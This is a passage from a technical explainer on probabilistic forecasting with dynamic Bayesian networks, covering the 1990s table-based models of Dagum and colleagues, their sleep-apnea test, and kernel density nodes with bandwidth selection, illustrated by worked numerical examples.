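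Theiler and colleagues describe the same reshuffling of errors as a way to generate artificial series without assuming normality, though it still assumes that the errors are independent. In the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², the errors of the linear model are the values themselves, so reshuffling them recovers the U-shaped stationary distribution. Forecasting with a smooth version of that distribution would raise the average log score from −1.07 to −0.45, but the forecast would be the same every day, even though each value determines the next.

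A simple bootstrap also handles the tails poorly, since it can't produce a one-step error larger than any in the record. With the heavy-tailed errors above, about 30% of one-year daily records contain no error beyond five standard deviations, and a bootstrap from one of those records would give such an error a probability of zero.

Forecasters can combine these fixes, using thresholds for the average, a GARCH equation for the spread and resampled errors for the shape of the error distribution. Each fix works if the forecaster has guessed correctly which departure from the classical assumptions the data contain. An expert can manage this for one familiar series, but a dozen variables that influence one another require many guesses about thresholds, links and variance equations. Even with these fixes, the models keep much of the rigidity that Dagum and colleagues criticized in 1992.

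## How did the dynamic network models of the 1990s drop both assumptions?

Around 1990, most applications of Bayesian networks, then known as belief networks, dealt with static problems, such as making a diagnosis from one set of findings. Kiærulff (2013), in *A computational scheme for reasoning in dynamic probabilistic networks*, first published in 1992, noted that the networks had worked best on such problems. Classical time-series methods could handle change over time, but Kiærulff thought them rather weak on nonlinear relations and complicated patterns of dependence.

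In the same year Dagum and colleagues, who worked in medical informatics at Stanford, combined the two approaches in what they called a dynamic network model. They developed it over the next three years, with Adam Seiver as fourth author on a 1995 paper. They dropped both classical assumptions with a single change, replacing the equation at each node with a probability table.

### Classes and tables

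The modeller first divides every continuous variable into classes, such as bands of temperature. If there is enough data, they then fill the probability tables by counting how often each class followed each combination of the parents' classes.

A table can predict the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², which no linear autoregression can. If today's values are divided into seven classes, each containing a seventh of the data, the average next value in each class explains 93% of the variance of the next value. The two-line threshold model explained slightly more, 95%, but only because its bend was in the right place, whereas the table can be built without knowing that the relation bends.

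The table doesn't assume normal errors either. In the AR(1) example, the errors cluster near −2 and 2, and a value around 5 was usually followed by one near 2 or 6. The row for values around 5 therefore has high probabilities near 2 and 6 and low ones in between. Other rows can have other shapes, so the spread can also change with the parents.

Using a table reduces the forecast's resolution. Suppose a table divides the earlier one-day demand forecast, with mean 47.1 and standard deviation 1.41 gigawatts, into bands of 3 gigawatts. It assigns a 2% probability to the band from 50 to 53 but doesn't show how that probability is distributed within the band. If the grid's capacity is 51 gigawatts, spreading the 2% evenly gives a 1.3% chance of a shortage, whereas the original forecast gives 0.3%.

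Narrower classes reduce this error but enlarge the table. With seven classes each for demand and temperature, the demand node has 49 rows of 6 free numbers, or 294 in total. With twenty classes each, it has 7,600 free numbers, while the linear equation for the same node has four. A table also ignores the order of the classes. Data from days at −4 and −6 degrees help a linear equation predict demand at −5, but a table with one-degree bands keeps separate counts for each band. Kernel estimates, which later networks adopted, need no classes.

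### One weight between the present and the past

Re-estimating every entry of a table after an outside event, such as a new trade policy, would take many new observations. Dagum and colleagues also judged that a full table has too many adjustable numbers to correct without bias. They therefore split the table in two and re-estimated only the weight between the halves. They kept the arcs fixed because they thought outside events change the strength of a dependence but rarely create or remove one. They gave the exception of a cartel that sets a price regardless of demand.

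In their model of American car sales in Japan, supply has four parents. Two are this month's demand and this month's industry health, and the other two are last month's price and last month's supply. The probability of high supply is a weighted average of two tables:

P(supply) = α Q(supply | demand, health) + (1 − α) R(supply | last price, last supply)

Every variable is either high or low. Here are the chances of high supply in the two tables:

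| This month's demand, health | Q | Last month's price, supply | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.55 | High, high | 0.90 |
| High, low | 0.25 | High, low | 0.40 |
| Low, high | 0.60 | Low, high | 0.40 |
| Low, low | 0.55 | Low, low | 0.10 |

After each month, the modeller picks the α that makes the last two observed supplies most probable. An invented twelve-month series illustrates this. Up to month 2, demand, health and price are high and supply is low. In month 3, demand drops and supply becomes high.

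Table Q gave the high supply of month 3 a probability of 0.60, and table R gave it 0.40. For the low supply of month 2, the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.60. The likelihood of both observations is therefore

L(α) = (0.40 + 0.20α)(0.60 − 0.15α)

This is largest at α = 1 on the range from 0 to 1, so the forecast for month 4 uses table Q alone. Table Q depends on next month's demand and health, which are still unknown, so the calculation averages over them. The network gives the industry an 85% chance of good health. Demand is high with probability 0.51 if the industry is healthy and 0.33 if it isn't, and the corresponding chances of high supply are 0.57 and 0.45. The weighted average chance of high supply is 0.56.

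In month 4 supply is high again. Table R now gives this a probability of 0.90, because supply was already high the month before, while table Q still gives 0.60. The likelihood becomes

L(α) = (0.90 − 0.30α)(0.40 + 0.20α)

with its peak at α = 0.5. The forecast for month 5 is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.73. The full series runs as follows.

| Month | Demand | Health | Price | Supply | α | Chance of high supply next month |
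|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | High | Low | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | High | High | High | Low | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Low | High | High | High | 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | Low | High | High | High | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Low | High | High | High | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Low | High | Low | High | 0 | 0.40 |
| 7 | Low | High | Low | High | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 8 | Low | High | Low | High | 1 | 0.56 |
| 9 | Low | Low | Low | Low | 1 | 0.56 |
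| 10 | Low | Low | Low | Low | 0 | 0.10 |
| 11 | Low | Low | Low | Low | 0 | 0.10 |

Two slips in the 1992 paper can confuse anyone who tries to reproduce its numbers. Dagum and colleagues define α in words as the likelihood that the prediction from earlier information is correct, but their formula attaches α to the table for the present, and their numbers follow the formula. They also print a forecast of 0.90 for month 6, but their table gives 0.40 when α is 0, the price is low and the supply is high. Their figure for month 7 is consistent with 0.40.

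In month 4 the likelihood peaks at 0.375 for a weight of 0.5 and is 0.36 for weights of 0 and 1, so there is very little evidence for 0.5 over either extreme. Dagum and colleagues call the estimate unbiased and optimal, but an estimate confined to values from 0 to 1 can't be unbiased in general, because if the true weight were 0, every wrong estimate would be too high.

Adapting the weight also makes the forecasts in this example worse. The ten forecasts that can be compared with the following month's supply have an average log score of −0.58. Leaving α at 0 throughout would have scored −0.43, and a coin flip −0.69. One reason is visible in month 9, when the industry's health has just collapsed. Because α is 1 and the network has no arc from this month's health to next month's, the forecast falls back on the long-run average of 0.56. Ten forecasts of an invented series prove little about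 the method, and this example shows only that the weight reacts to events.

Dagum and colleagues also proposed a multiplicative version, which raises the two tables to the powers α and 1 − α, multiplies them and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 and equal weights, it gives 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the weighted average.

### What the split saves and what it costs

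Splitting a table greatly reduces the data needed to estimate it. Dagum and Galper (2013), in *Additive Belief-Network Models*, first published in 1993, consider a variable with ten parents that can each take four values. The full table has 4¹⁰ rows, about a million. To estimate a row by counting, they want at least ten cases of it, which requires about 10⁷ cases in total. Two tables with five parents each have 4⁵ = 1,024 rows each, and about 10⁴ cases are enough because every case counts once in each table. With one case per day, the record would have to cover about 27 years instead of 27,000. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that all rows occur equally often.

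Dagum and Galper call this an additive decomposition. It is an approximation, and they show where it fails with an example adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglary or a riot can set off an alarm. Suppose that each is rare and that the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 after a burglary and 0.5 after a riot. If the two causes act independently, the chance that the alarm sounds when both occur is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.5 cannot exceed 0.8.

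An additive split can't represent independent causes that reinforce each other. Dagum and Galper point to multiplicative decompositions as a remedy. The 1992 version doesn't solve the problem because its two powers add up to 1, so for a variable with two classes, its result still lies between the two tables' probabilities.

The split is easier to defend when the causes depend on each other. If riots lead to burglaries, or if an unpopular jury verdict makes both more likely, then news of a riot adds less information once a burglary is known. Dagum and Galper therefore let each parent have its own table if every pair of parents is dependent. Otherwise, a parent must share a table with any parent that is independent of it. For example, if earthquakes also set off the alarm and are independent of burglaries and riots, one table would cover burglary and earthquake, and the other would cover riot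 and earthquake.

By that rule, the car-sales model should not have been split as it was. Its forecasts treat next month's demand and health as independent of this month's price and supply, and the split separates exactly these pairs. Dagum, Galper and colleagues (1995), in *Uncertain Reasoning and Forecasting*, stated the missing condition. They defined "noncontemporaneous intercausal dependence" as a dependence between causes at different times, and wrote that assuming it makes forecasting tractable and allows large models to be built from far fewer observations. They used the method to predict the outcomes of critically ill patients, a domain they described as nonlinear and dynamic.

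Even when the parents depend on each other, a weighted average of two distributions is a weak way to combine evidence. Dagum and colleagues justify it partly by the precedent of the Kalman filter, which also contains a weighted average, but the filter averages two numbers rather than two distributions. In the earlier filter example, a forecast of 4 and a reading of 2, each with variance 1, gave an estimate of 3 with variance 0.5. An equal mixture of normal distributions centered on 4 and 2, each with variance 1, also has mean 3, but its variance is 2. Uncertainty falls in the filter because the forecast and the reading are both used as evidence about the same quantity, whereas it rises in the mixture because only one of the two distributions is assumed to be right.

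The temperature and demand network has the same problem. Yesterday's demand and today's temperature are clearly correlated, so the rule allows the split. Today's demand has a standard deviation of 1.91 gigawatts given only today's temperature, 1.57 given only yesterday's demand, and 1 given both. Mixing the first two distributions never brings the standard deviation below 1.57, whatever the weights. A linear equation with four numbers would give a sharper forecast, since the relation in this network is linear.

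The split also saves computation. Dagum and Galper tested it on part of ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care, by splitting the four parents of one variable into two pairs. If every variable in that part had five values, the split would replace the largest table in the standard exact calculation, which has 5⁵ = 3,125 entries, with two tables of 5³ = 125 entries each.

Dagum and Galper measured the loss of accuracy by the cross-entropy (usually called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average log score that the approximate network loses relative to the full one. At the best weight, 0.485, it was 0.311. In natural logarithms, the full network typically gives a record about 1.4 times as much probability. They considered this small enough to call the two networks comparable. They also compared the overall probabilities of single variables. Only one variable differed,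 with 0.443, 0.261 and 0.297 for its three values in place of 0.444, 0.272 and 0.283. This is a lenient test, because an approximation can get every variable right on its own and still misrepresent how they move together.

### The sleep-apnea test

The first substantial forecasting test used medical data. People with sleep apnea stop breathing for up to 45 seconds at a time, often hundreds of times a night, and a warning before each pause could help treat them. *Forecasting Sleep Apnea with Dynamic Network Models* (Dagum and Galper, 2013, first published in 1993) used 34,000 recordings from the 1991 Santa Fe time series competition. According to PhysioNet, an archive that distributes the data, the recordings come from a single patient in a Boston sleep laboratory, with a reading every half second. The variables are heart rate, chest volume, blood oxygen and sleep state.

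Dagum and Galper built the model in four steps:

1. A clustering program cut each of the three continuous variables into seven classes.
2. A search algorithm proposed arcs that made the data probable, and the researchers revised them using what they knew of the heart and lungs. In the final network, chest volume depends on its last two values.
3. They made two copies of the network, one with only the contemporaneous arcs and one with only the lagged arcs, and filled the tables of each by counting cases.
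4. Each variable received its own weight between the two tables, which the program re-estimated as new readings arrived. In this paper α is the weight on the past, the reverse of the 1992 formula.

They considered three ways to update the weights, and minimizing squared forecast errors gave the best forecasts. They discounted old errors by a factor θ per reading, so an error from three readings ago counts θ³ times as much as a current one. The usual recommendation for θ is 0.7 to 0.95, and the best value for the sleep data was slightly lower. At 0.7, the last ten readings carry 97% of the total weight, so the model's balance between present and past depended on roughly the last five seconds.

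They built the model from the first 27,000 readings, almost four hours, and forecast the remaining 7,000 from one to ten steps ahead. The test data came from the same patient on the same night, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work for other patients. The longest forecasts were five seconds ahead, which is short compared with a pause of 45 seconds.

Dagum and Galper report error measures for one-step forecasts of the first 400 test readings, which cover 200 seconds and include an apnea episode. The mean percentage error shows bias, because errors in opposite directions cancel, and the mean absolute percentage error shows the typical size of an error. The forecasts of heart rate and chest volume had negligible bias. The chest volume forecasts followed every turning point, but had the largest mean absolute percentage error because that series swings rapidly. The heart rate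 forecasts were too low at the peaks, too high at the troughs and slow to adapt to the apnea episode.

The forecasts followed blood oxygen closely until the patient stopped breathing, the event a doctor would most want to forecast. After that, they turned when the series turned but missed the level of the troughs. Dagum and Galper blame the classes used to group the readings, which were too coarse between 5,700 and 6,500 on the sensor's scale, the range of the episode. Their point forecast is the average of the predicted distribution. When the whole depth of a trough falls within one or two classes, a shallow trough and a deep one give nearly the same average.

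Fixed classes work less well when a sensor drifts. The chest and oxygen sensors were known to drift, and a technician rescaled them from time to time. A class that stood for normal oxygen early in the night could stand for something else a few hours later. Re-estimating the weight between two tables doesn't fix this, because both tables use the same class boundaries.

The test does not show whether dropping the classical assumptions helped. Dagum and Galper reported no linear benchmark, such as a vector autoregression fitted to the same 27,000 readings. For a slowly changing series, repeating the last value might also forecast well half a second ahead. They also evaluated only the point forecasts. The main advantage of a table over a normal distribution is the shape of the predictive distribution, which a percentage error does not measure. A log score, or a count of how often outcomes fell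 inside the 90% intervals, would have tested this advantage.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

To forecast beyond the first step, Dagum and Galper entered each variable's first-step forecast distribution as its starting distribution and ran the network again. This is better than the sliding-window shortcut, which enters only a single number. But their method carries each variable's distribution forward separately, as if the variables were independent.

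In the two-day demand forecast, tomorrow's temperature and demand have a covariance of −2 because demand is high on cold days. Carrying that covariance forward gives the correct standard deviation of 2.08 gigawatts for the day after tomorrow. Treating the two as independent gives 1.83, so a nominal 90% interval contains the outcome about 85% of the time. The sliding window gave a standard deviation of 1.41, and its interval contained the outcome 74% of the time.

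In other networks the error can instead make the forecast too wide. The direction of the error is hard to guess for the sleep data, but the variables were certainly dependent. During an episode the heart rate rose while the oxygen fell, and every breath in slowed the heart. Kiærulff's 1992 scheme keeps such dependence by passing a joint distribution from one slice to the next.

### What stayed classical

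The tables could take any shape, but much of the fitting and checking still came from linear Gaussian practice. The squared error in the sleep-apnea model depends only on the average of the forecast distribution. A forecast with one peak at 4 and a forecast with equal peaks at 2 and 6 have the same average, so they get the same squared error, even when the outcomes are always near 2 or 6. Dagum and Galper defended least squares on the standard ground that it is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the forecast errors are independent and normal. This defence relies on normal errors for estimating the weights, an assumption that the tables had made unnecessary.

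The recommended check on a finished model did the same. Dagum and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the residuals of a correctly specified model should be independent and normally distributed around zero. Checking independence makes sense, because correlation between successive errors means the model has missed something predictable. But checking normality does not, because a correct model's residuals need not be normal. In the car-sales example, supply is either high or low, so when the forecast probability of high supply is 0.90, the residual is either 0.1 or −0.9. No correct model of that series could have normally distributed residuals, so a modeller who followed the advice would reject the true probabilities.

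## How can a kernel estimate replace the linear equation at a node?

With a kernel estimate, the model keeps the past observations and gives more weight to those more similar to the present situation. It doesn't need to group them into classes, as the probability tables of the early 1990s did.

### Bumps instead of classes

Start with a single variable and N past values x₁, …, x_N. Put a small bell curve with standard deviation h on each value and average the curves:

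f̂(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(x; xⱼ, h)

Here φ(x; m, s) is the height at x of a normal density with mean m and standard deviation s. Each bump is a kernel, and h is the bandwidth. The result is a valid density because it is an average of N densities.

The shape of the kernel matters little. Atienza (2021), in *Nonparametric Models and Bayesian Networks. Applications to Anomaly Detection*, compares common kernels and finds that the normal kernel needs only about 5% more observations than the most efficient one, which is shaped like an upside-down parabola. Most networks use normal kernels because they are easy to marginalise and condition on.

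The bandwidth, h, matters much more than the shape of the kernel. Atienza drew 1,000 values from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with standard deviation 1. A bandwidth of 0.0175 gave a jagged curve that was hard to interpret (undersmoothing), 0.35 came close to the true density, and 1.4 gave a single broad hump (oversmoothing). On average, a kernel estimate is the true density blurred by the kernel, which raises the variance of each hump from 1 to 1 + h². These two humps merge once h passes about 1.12.

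With several variables, the bumps become multidimensional and a bandwidth matrix H replaces h. H is the covariance matrix of each bump, so its diagonal entries are variances, and a bandwidth of 0.5 appears as 0.25.

### From a joint density to a forecast

A node needs the density of the child given its parents, which is the joint density of child and parents divided by the density of the parents alone. Hofmann and Tresp (1996), in *Discovering Structure in Continuous Variables Using Bayesian Networks*, estimated both densities with kernels and used the ratio as the node distribution. Write xⱼ for the parent value in the j-th stored case and yⱼ for the child value that went with it. In a series that depends only on its own last value, yⱼ is the value that followed xⱼ, and the pair is a stored transition. With bandwidth h for the parent and g for the child, the ratio is

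p̂(y | x) = Σⱼ φ(x; xⱼ, h) φ(y; yⱼ, g) / Σₖ φ(x; xₖ, h)

The factors 1/N have cancelled. The denominator does not depend on y, so one can divide each term of the sum by it:

p̂(y | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) φ(y; yⱼ, g), with wⱼ(x) = φ(x; xⱼ, h) / Σₖ φ(x; xₖ, h)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the forecast is a mixture of normal distributions with one component per stored transition. A transition gets a large weight if it started near the present value. To draw from the forecast, a program picks a stored transition with probability equal to its weight and adds a normal error with standard deviation g to the value where that transition ended.

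With several parents, x and xⱼ are lists of values, and a case gets much weight only if it is close in all of them. For the demand node, each stored case holds one past day's demand and temperature and the previous day's demand. A two-year record takes 2,190 numbers, plus six for the bandwidth matrix, while the linear equation takes four.

### Three stored transitions

Suppose the record contains only the transitions −1 to 2, 0 to 0 and 1 to 2, the present value is 0.9, and both bandwidths are 0.5. The transition from 1 started 0.1 away from the present value, so its kernel has a relative height of exp(−0.1²/0.5) = 0.980. The kernels for the transitions from 0 and −1 have relative heights of exp(−0.9²/0.5) = 0.198 and exp(−1.9²/0.5) = 0.0007. Dividing by the total of 1.179 gives weights of 0.832 for the transition from 1, 0.168 for the one from 0 and 0.001 for the one from −1.

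The mean of the forecast is 2 × 0.832 + 0 × 0.168 + 2 × 0.001 = 1.66, using the weights before rounding. A straight line fitted to the three transitions is flat at 1.33, because the two outer points are equally high, so a linear equation would forecast 1.33 whatever the present value was.

| Present value | Weight of −1 → 2 | Weight of 0 → 0 | Weight of 1 → 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
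| −0.9 | 0.832 | 0.168 | 0.001 | 1.66 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 1.66 | 0.90 |

The mean follows a curve because the weights change with the present value while the stored next values stay put. (Statisticians know this weighted average as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator.)

The forecast from 0.9 also has two peaks. Its density is 0.66 at 2, drops to 0.11 at 1 and rises to 0.13 at 0. A forecast has several peaks when similar past situations led to clearly different outcomes, as with the smelter that either runs or sits idle. The forecast from 0.9 is also skewed, because the smaller peak lies on only one side of the larger one. In a longer record, skewness would come from a minority of nearby cases that ended far above or far below the rest.

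The variance of the forecast is the squared child bandwidth plus the weighted variance of the next values. The second term changes with the present value, so the forecast can be narrow in calm conditions and wide in gusty ones without a separate variance equation like GARCH. But some of this spread is an artefact of mixing different transitions. At a present value of 0.5, the estimate combines transitions from 0 and from 1, and it doesn't separate noise in the series from a steep rise in its average between the two. A smaller parent bandwidth would reduce this problem, but with so few cases the forecast would then depend on a single transition.

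### Why the two bandwidths must agree

The formula above used the same parent bandwidth on both sides of the fraction. Atienza, Bielza and Larrañaga (2021), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Networks*, show that it has to. The probabilities of all possible next values must add up to 1, so the numerator, integrated over y, must equal the denominator for every present value x. Write the bandwidth matrix of the joint estimate in blocks:

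H = [ a  b ; b  C ]

where a belongs to the child, C to the parents, and b links the two. Integrating a joint normal bump over y leaves a normal bump over the parents with covariance matrix C. The integrated numerator is therefore a sum of bumps with matrix C, and it matches the denominator for any data set only if the denominator also uses C.

The parent bandwidths in the numerator and denominator must match, or the estimated probabilities of all next values generally won't add up to 1. In the three-transition example, a parent bandwidth of 0.5 in the numerator and 1 in the denominator makes them add up to 1.29 when the present value is 0.9, and to less than 0.005 when it is 3. Such a curve is not a valid forecast, and its log score is meaningless. Matching the bandwidths also leaves only H to choose, since H determines C. Hofmann and Tresp met the condition by using one width per node for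 the child and all its parents. This is simple, but it treats a degree of temperature and a gigawatt of demand as equally large unless one rescales the data first.

### Tilted kernels

If b is zero, each component of the forecast sits exactly at a stored next value. Bumps with a nonzero b are tilted ellipses, and the components move. The joint bump for case j is a normal distribution centred at (yⱼ, xⱼ), so the conditioning rule that gave the temperature from the demand earlier applies to it directly. Given the present parent value x, component j has

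mean yⱼ + (b/C)(x − xⱼ) and variance a − b²/C

With several parents, b/C becomes the matrix product bᵀC⁻¹. *Hybrid semiparametric Bayesian networks* (Atienza, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2022) gives the general formula. The weights stay the same, but each past outcome is now corrected for the gap between its starting point and the present one.

The most common way to choose H, the normal reference rule, makes it a multiple of the sample covariance matrix of child and parents. The multiple cancels in b/C, which leaves the covariance of child and parent divided by the variance of the parent. That is the slope β of the ordinary regression line. If the line has intercept α and the j-th case lies eⱼ above it, then yⱼ = α + βxⱼ + eⱼ, and the mean of component j becomes

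α + βxⱼ + eⱼ + β(x − xⱼ) = α + βx + eⱼ

Under this rule, a kernel node takes the linear forecast, adds each past error to it, and weights the errors by how similar the past situation was to the present one. The bootstrap for linear models works the same way, except that it weights the errors equally and doesn't smooth each one into a small bell curve. If the relation is linear and the errors don't depend on the parents, the weighting introduces no systematic error. The only lasting distortion is that the forecast variance is slightly too large, by about 10% with one parent and 1,000 cases.

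The regression line through the three transitions was flat, so tilting the kernels would not have moved the components. If we add the starting value to each next value, the transitions become −1 to 1, 0 to 0 and 1 to 3, and the slope becomes 1. From 0.9, untilted kernels put the two main components at 3 and 0, while tilted kernels put them at 2.9 and 0.9. Tilting reduces the variance of the component means from 1.26 to 0.56 because the upward trend no longer counts as noise. This is the argument for using a full bandwidth matrix instead of a diagonal one. Tilting removes only the overall trend, so the correction is too small where the curve is steeper than the regression line and too large where it is flatter.

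### Why maximum likelihood fails

Maximum likelihood sets the weights of a linear equation, but it always gives a kernel estimate a bandwidth of zero. Atienza and colleagues explain that this happens because the estimate is scored on the same data it is built from. Each stored value has its own bump centered on it, and the bump gets taller as it gets narrower.

In the three-transition example, bandwidths of 0.01 give each stored transition a density of about 40, and bandwidths of 0.0001 give about 4,000. The density grows without limit as the bandwidths shrink. But with bandwidths of 0.01, the forecast from 0.9 is a spike at 2, and if the next value is 1.9, the forecast's log score is −46.

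Hofmann and Tresp avoided this by leave-one-out cross-validation. They computed each case's density from all the other cases and chose the width with the highest total log density. A case's own kernel then no longer adds to its density, and a tiny width gives an isolated case almost no density, which pushes the chosen width up.

### Three ways to choose the bandwidth

Later work on these networks has mostly aimed at a different target, the squared gap between the estimated and the true density, added up over all values and averaged over possible data sets. For one variable and a large sample, this error is approximately

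1/(2√π N h) + (h⁴/4) ∫ f″(x)² dx

The first term is the random variation in the estimate, which shrinks as the bandwidth grows. The second is the error from smoothing, which grows with the bandwidth and is largest where the true density f is strongly curved. The best bandwidth balances the two, but it depends on the unknown curvature f″.

The normal reference rule computes the curvature as if the data were normal. For d variables, counting the child, this gives

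H = (4 / (N(d + 2)))^(2/(d+4)) × sample covariance matrix

and with one parent the multiplier is simply N^(−1/3). It takes almost no time to compute. Its weakness is a little ironic, since the node was supposed to get rid of the normal distribution. A normal density is smoother than most, so the rule tends to choose too large a bandwidth. For the 1,000 two-humped values it gives about 0.48, compared with the 0.35 that worked well.

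Unbiased cross-validation does not assume any shape. It multiplies out the squared gap and drops the part that the bandwidth cannot affect, which leaves

∫ f̂(z)² dz − (2/N) Σᵢ f̂₋ᵢ(zᵢ)

where z stands for child and parents together, and f̂₋ᵢ is the estimate without case i. A computer searches for the H that makes this smallest. The criterion is right on average, hence "unbiased", but varies a lot from sample to sample, often has several local minima and tends to undersmooth. Rounded data can defeat it altogether. For a node with one parent, it drives the bandwidth to zero once the number of exactly tied pairs of transitions exceeds a sixth of the number of cases, which can easily happen if someone records demand in whole gigawatts.

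A plug-in rule estimates the curvature with a separate kernel estimate, called a pilot, and puts the result into the error formula. The pilot needs its own bandwidth, and the best one depends on still higher derivatives. In practice, one stops after one or two stages and sets the last pilot's bandwidth with a version of the normal rule. The error from this shortcut matters less with each added stage. Smoothed cross-validation, a similar method, also uses a pilot estimate.

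Forecasting at a node requires a good estimate of the conditional density of the child given its parents, but all three bandwidth rules are designed for estimating their joint density. For example, with 1,000 values from the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², the normal rule sets both bandwidths to about 0.22. When the present value is 0, the next value is exactly 1, but the kernel forecast has a mean of about 0.89 and a standard deviation of about 0.27. This is far better than the linear forecast of 0, but much less precise than the data allow.

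### What the comparisons found

Atienza and colleagues tested the bandwidth rules on 100 randomly generated networks with four continuous and four discrete variables. They trained on 10,000 cases and scored 1,000 new ones. The true networks had an average total log-likelihood of −9,480. Networks with only linear Gaussian nodes for the continuous variables reached about −10,403. Networks that could use kernel nodes reached −9,786 with the normal rule and −9,623 with the plug-in rule, so the plug-in rule closed about half of the gap between the normal rule and the true networks. On samples of 200, both the plug-in rule and unbiased cross-validation did badly because of outliers.

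Alejandre, Bielza and Larrañaga made the larger comparison in *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks*. They built networks of 5, 10 and 15 nodes, each in a smooth, medium and rough version, where the rough densities had more and sharper peaks. For each of the nine combinations, they drew ten training sets at each of four sizes, from 200 to 20,000 cases, and scored the fitted networks on 1,000 new cases. Every method received the correct arcs and node types, so only the bandwidths differed. The error is the distance between the log-likelihoods of the fitted and true networks. The table gives the median error per new case, in nats, for three of the nine combinations.

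| Network | Rule | 200 cases | 2,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nodes, medium | Normal rule | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| | Unbiased cross-validation | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 nodes, smooth | Normal rule | 10.1 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| | Unbiased cross-validation | 267 | 28.0 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 15 nodes, medium | Normal rule | 209 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
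| | Unbiased cross-validation | 20,929 | 272 | 41.0 | 41.5 |

Cross-validation had a lower median error than the normal rule in one of the nine combinations with 200 cases, five with 2,000, six with 10,000 and seven with 20,000. The normal rule improves slowly with more data because its bias toward wide bumps doesn't shrink fast enough. Cross-validation doesn't have this bias, but it can fail badly when data are scarce.

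A bandwidth that is far too small can produce an error of 20,929 nats per case, so the figure need not be a misprint. The logarithm of a normal kernel falls with the square of the distance from its centre, and at 200 bandwidths it has dropped by 20,000. This also casts doubt on the reason Alejandre, Bielza and Larrañaga give for using the log-likelihood as a yardstick, which is that a smaller squared error in the density leads directly to a smaller error in the log-likelihood. That need not hold in the tails. Where the true density is nearly zero, an estimate that is far too low hardly affects the squared error but can greatly reduce the log-likelihood.

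The plug-in rule and smoothed cross-validation should have been the best in theory, but one or the other had the lowest median error in only 4 of the 18 comparisons that included them. They were also so slow that the researchers ran them only up to 2,000 cases. For the smooth ten-node network with 2,000 cases, the plug-in rule took a median of 14.6 hours and smoothed cross-validation 21 hours, even with graphics processors. Unbiased cross-validation took 35 seconds for 2,000 cases and 91 minutes for 20,000. The normal rule took a fraction of a second.

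This disagrees with the 2022 result, in which the plug-in rule beat unbiased cross-validation. The later researchers suspect that the difference comes from their optimisation algorithm, which has to search for the best matrix at every stage. The 2022 networks also had at most three continuous parents per node, and the plug-in rule did best there with 10,000 cases. The later study didn't test the rule with that many cases.

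The pattern was similar but less consistent on real data. On MetroPT-3, a set of sensor readings from a metro train, the normal rule did better with 10,000 readings and cross-validation did better with 20,000 to 50,000. The normal rule also did clearly better on a data set of 19,020 gamma-ray telescope events, a size at which cross-validation should have done well. None of these tests measured forecasts. Even the train test did not, because its training data included readings taken after the ones being scored. All the rules also treat the stored cases as independent draws, but successive transitions in a time series are not independent.

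For a forecaster, the normal rule is a sensible starting point, and unbiased cross-validation is worth trying once there are several thousand cases and few parents. Alejandre, Bielza and Larrañaga suggest using the normal rule while searching for the arcs and cross-validation for the final bandwidths. Checking the result on later data that neither step has used would be prudent, since a single tiny bandwidth can spoil the log score of the whole network.

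### When the present lies outside the record

A kernel node, like a linear equation, gives a forecast for any input, but for extreme inputs it relies on very little data. If the present value in the three-transition example is 3, the nearest starting point is 1, four bandwidths away. The next nearest is six bandwidths away, and its kernel is more than 20,000 times lower, so the transition from 1 gets practically all the weight. The forecast is a single bell curve centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At 0.9, in the middle of the data, the standard deviation was 0.90, so the forecast at 3 shows less uncertainty even though there is less data nearby.

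Tilted kernels move that single bell curve. With the sloping transitions, −1 to 1, 0 to 0 and 1 to 3, untilted kernels leave the forecast from 3 at the last stored outcome, 3, while tilted kernels move it along the regression slope to 5. This is reasonable if the trend continues, but the fitted slope can be wrong outside the stored data. In a cold region, a straight line fitted to a full year of demand and temperature slopes downward because heating dominates. On a record hot day, tilted kernels would then lower the demand forecast for each degree above the hottest stored day, even though air conditioning is raising demand.

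The denominator of the ratio estimates how common the present parent values are, so a forecaster can use it, without extra computation, to spot forecasts with little data behind them. In the example it is 0.31 at 0.9, 0.036 at 2 and 0.00009 at 3. The forecaster can set a threshold below which the program widens the forecast or uses a linear node instead. At a present value of 21, very far from the data, all three kernel heights round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program divides zero by zero. Working with logarithms and subtracting the largest one before converting back avoids this, though the answer still depends on one transition.

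The current combination of parent values may have few or no close matches in the stored data, even if each value is within its usual range. High demand yesterday is common in winter and a mild temperature today is common in spring, but few stored days have both. Such gaps become common as parents are added, and irrelevant parents add distance between cases that are alike in the relevant ones. Hofmann and Tresp saw this effect in data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods, where they predicted the share of land in non-retail business from the other 13 variables. They removed predictors one at a time, chose a new width after each removal, and found that the cross-validated log-likelihood kept rising until only three predictors were left.

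Discrete parents can also leave a kernel estimate with too little data. If one parent is the type of day, Atienza and colleagues would fit a separate estimate for working days, weekends and public holidays, each from its own cases and with its own bandwidth matrix. The amount of smoothing can then differ between groups, but some groups may have very few cases. When the researchers looked into why a longer search for arcs had produced worse networks on real data, they found a few test cases with extremely low scores. These had rare combinations of discrete parent values, some of which appeared in fewer than five training cases.

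## What other flexible distributions can a node use, and which assumption does each drop?

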